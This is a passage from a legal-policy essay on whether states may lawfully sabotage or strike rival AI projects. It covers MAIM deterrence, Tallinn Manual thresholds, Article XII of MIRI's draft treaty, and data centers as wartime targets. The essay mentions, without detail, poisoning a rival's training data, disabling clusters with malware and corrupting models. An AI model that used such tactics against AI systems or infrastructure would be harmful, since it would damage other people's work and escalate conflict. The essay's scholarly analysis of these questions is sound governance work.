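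*An Unserious Justification*, written by someone who has helped draft such letters, finds this unconvincing, partly because mediators expected talks to continue the following week. The International Bar Association also applied the *Caroline* test and rejected the American and Israeli reasons, according to Canadian Lawyer's *IBA, United Nations flag international law breaches in US-Iran-Israel conflict*. But Washington argued that the threat was imminent instead of claiming a right to preventive war, which suggests that it still feels some need to justify itself under the old rule. A government that wanted to bomb a data center would probably stretch "imminent" in the same way.

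### Sabotage on the legal scale

The best-known guide to the law on cyberattacks is the Tallinn Manual, which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center. It is not binding. In the experts' view, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Applied to the escalation ladder, this gives roughly the following results:

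| Action | Use of force? | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a laboratory | No | No general ban in peacetime, but the method used may be illegal |
| Corrupting training data | Very unlikely | May be illegal coercion or a breach of sovereignty |
| Shutting down cooling without lasting damage | Disputed | Depends on how serious the effects are |
| Destroying chips with malware | Probably | May be grave enough to count as an armed attack |
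| Hitting a data center with missiles | Yes | Very likely an armed attack, which would allow force in self-defense |

International law leaves governments considerable room for less escalatory measures. In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully poison the data China uses to train AI. They don't recommend it, but they conclude that it would probably not be a use of force, and that no rule makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself.

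Sabotage could still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think whether it does depends on the intended outcome. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions might be illegal, while a more limited operation might not be.

Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage under MAIM to show a rival that others object to its project and will go further if it continues. An operation meant to change another government's policy looks much more like coercion than one that secretly makes a model worse. Sabotage may therefore be easiest to defend in law when the victim never learns its purpose, but then it cannot serve as a warning.

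Governments also disagree about how international law applies to cyber operations. Britain does not accept that a cyber intrusion short of illegal intervention breaks a separate rule of sovereignty. France believes an intrusion into its systems may break that rule, and the African Union took a similarly strict position in 2024. The Netherlands has said that a cyber operation with very serious financial or economic effects might count as force even without physical damage. The National (2026) still described state-sponsored cyber warfare as a legal gray area.

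Stuxnet shows how little state practice there is to rely on. The first Tallinn Manual reports that its experts agreed that damaging Iran's centrifuges was a use of force but were divided over whether it was also an armed attack. Corn and Jensen point out that no state has publicly called Stuxnet a use of force, let alone an armed attack.

The ICJ treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, while the United States claims a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force. In a crisis, China might destroy a few thousand American chips with malware, believing that the United States could not lawfully respond with missiles, while the American government believed that it could.

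### Why countermeasures stop short of force

A state that suffers an illegal act can take countermeasures, which means breaking an obligation it owes the offender in order to make the offender comply with the law again. Under the International Law Commission's rules, countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They also may not involve the threat or use of force, so a state cannot use them to justify a war over a broken trade agreement.

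Without a treaty, other states have little legal basis for acting against an AI project. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, and that in most cases it isn't illegal intervention. The research therefore doesn't justify self-defense, and usually doesn't justify countermeasures.

If a treaty set a ceiling and China exceeded it, China would be breaking an obligation to the United States. The United States could then lawfully withhold chips it had promised to supply, and might also be allowed to carry out a cyber operation that would normally breach China's sovereignty. Pausing a cluster without damaging it might be lawful, but burning the chips would not be. An off-switch that both governments had agreed to would be better still, because neither would break any obligation by using it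 as agreed.

### What a treaty can authorize

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement lets members destroy one another's AI hardware as a last resort and has them promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. Corn and Jensen list consent as one basis for lawfully using force on another state's territory. If China had agreed that others could destroy an illegal cluster, an attack on one might look like enforcing a contract.

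A government caught cheating would probably withdraw its consent before it was attacked. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can give up the right to withdraw consent. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in member states in cases of genocide and war crimes, so advance consent has some precedent. But under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations take priority over those in other treaties, and a state cannot waive a peremptory norm. Article XII is probably easiest to defend if the target state still accepts the agreement or the Security Council has approved the attack.

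Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Article XII, including UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. These are good evidence that states will use force against weapons programs, but weaker evidence that they may lawfully do so, because only the sanctions clearly had the Security Council's approval.

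Article XII also covers countries that never joined the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a country outside it without that country's consent. If Uganda had not joined, the United States and China could promise not to punish each other for bombing a data center there, but they could not waive Uganda's right not to be bombed.

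The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same problem. Its members could presume that one another's unauthorized projects were meant to produce superintelligence, but that presumption would not make an outsider's training run an armed attack. The draft also allows attacks on states that have withdrawn, although their consent would seem to end with their membership.

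The Security Council could impose an AI ceiling on all UN members, including those that had refused to sign a treaty. There is a precedent in Resolution 1540, which in 2004 required every state to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. If the United States and China supported the ceiling, they would still have to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to veto the resolution.

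### Inspections obtained by threat

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through a threat or use of force that violated the Charter. Suppose the United States threatens to destroy China's largest data centers with missiles unless China admits inspectors within 30 days, and China signs an inspection agreement on the last day. China could later expel the inspectors and argue that it was never obliged to admit them.

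A state that wanted to void an agreement because it was made under threat would need good evidence of the threat. When Iceland suggested that it had made a fishing agreement with Britain under pressure, the International Court of Justice accepted in 1973 that force makes an agreement void but dismissed the complaint as too vague. An ultimatum with a date and a list of targets would be much easier to prove.

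Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to pressure reluctant states into "win-win arrangements". This conflicts with Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which voids treaties procured by the unlawful threat or use of force. They could partly avoid the problem by relying on threats short of force. The states that drafted the convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not add it to Article 52, so an inspection treaty obtained through a chip embargo would probably be valid.

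A general fear of war is different from an ultimatum. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when each could destroy the other, but neither had threatened to attack unless the other signed. Two states in a standoff could probably make a valid treaty if they bargained over its terms and both accepted limits.

An invalid treaty might still hold as long as the threat behind it was believable. It would run into trouble if the threat later faded and governments tried to rely on the inspections alone, which is the transition MAIM's supporters hope to make.

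### When a data center is a military objective

Once a war has started, international humanitarian law determines whether each attack is legal. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) after Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon facilities, explains when a data center counts as a military objective. The data center must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. UNIDIR found no public information on whether the three facilities were directly supporting military operations.

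A data center that runs an army's targeting software could well qualify as a lawful target. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces identify, locate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. A data center that is only training the next commercial model is harder to justify as a target, because the advantage of destroying it may depend on abilities the model will never have.

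The attacker must also consider civilians who use the same building. In 2021 a fire at one French data center took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Under MIRI's draft, members must limit harm to civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law is stricter. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission cannot succeed any other way.

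AI researchers would normally be protected as civilians, but Tsagourias argues that nuclear scientists can become lawful targets if they are actively developing weapons and are hard to replace. The Red Cross's guidance treats scientists' work as indirect participation in war, which does not remove their protection. Scher and colleagues cite one AI executive's estimate that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. If a government accepted Tsagourias's argument and regarded frontier models as weapons, it might put these people on a target list.

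A data center's status as a military objective does not give anyone the right to start a war by bombing it. In its letter on Iran, the United States blurred this distinction by describing the 2026 attack as part of an "ongoing" conflict, although Just Security notes that the earlier fighting had ended in a ceasefire. States that had been sabotaging each other's AI projects for months might be tempted to use the same argument to justify missile strikes.

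### Who is the aggressor, and who decides

Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threats under MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a bid for dominance through superintelligence, which they say "can be considered an act of war". They see sabotage as a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power.

RAND's argument is stronger under present law. The UN Charter does not use the term "act of war", and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires armed force, such as an invasion, a bombardment or a blockade. Building a data center involves none of these, whatever its owner intends to do with the results, so a state that struck first would have to justify its use of force.

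The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja is stronger as a moral argument. A state that races to superintelligence may endanger every other country without their consent, and the law gives those countries little protection until an attack is close. But if each government could decide for itself when a rival was seeking dominance, China could use the same argument to justify bombing American data centers, citing American AI companies' stated plans to automate AI research. A ban on racing, by treaty or Security Council resolution, would address the danger without leaving that decision to each government.

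Enforcing a ban against the strongest states would still be difficult. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on certain measures for settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. The United States could therefore veto any action against an American laboratory, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. A veto can also block efforts to enforce ICJ rulings. After the court ruled against the United States in Nicaragua's case in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

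In a treaty, the permanent members of the Security Council could promise not to use their vetoes in cases about their own AI projects. A veto that broke this promise would still block the Council, though other states would take it as a sign that the vetoing state had something to hide. The book's draft treaty avoids this problem for inspections, which need only a majority of the treaty's own 15-member council.

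States could also agree on penalties that take effect without a vote. For example, if a government kept inspectors out for more than 24 hours, the treaty could automatically allow the other members to stop selling it chips and to suspend their own limits on AI. These penalties would be lawful because they don't involve force. The heaviest penalty against the United States or China would probably be the other country resuming its own AI project, which would restart the race that the treaty was supposed to end.
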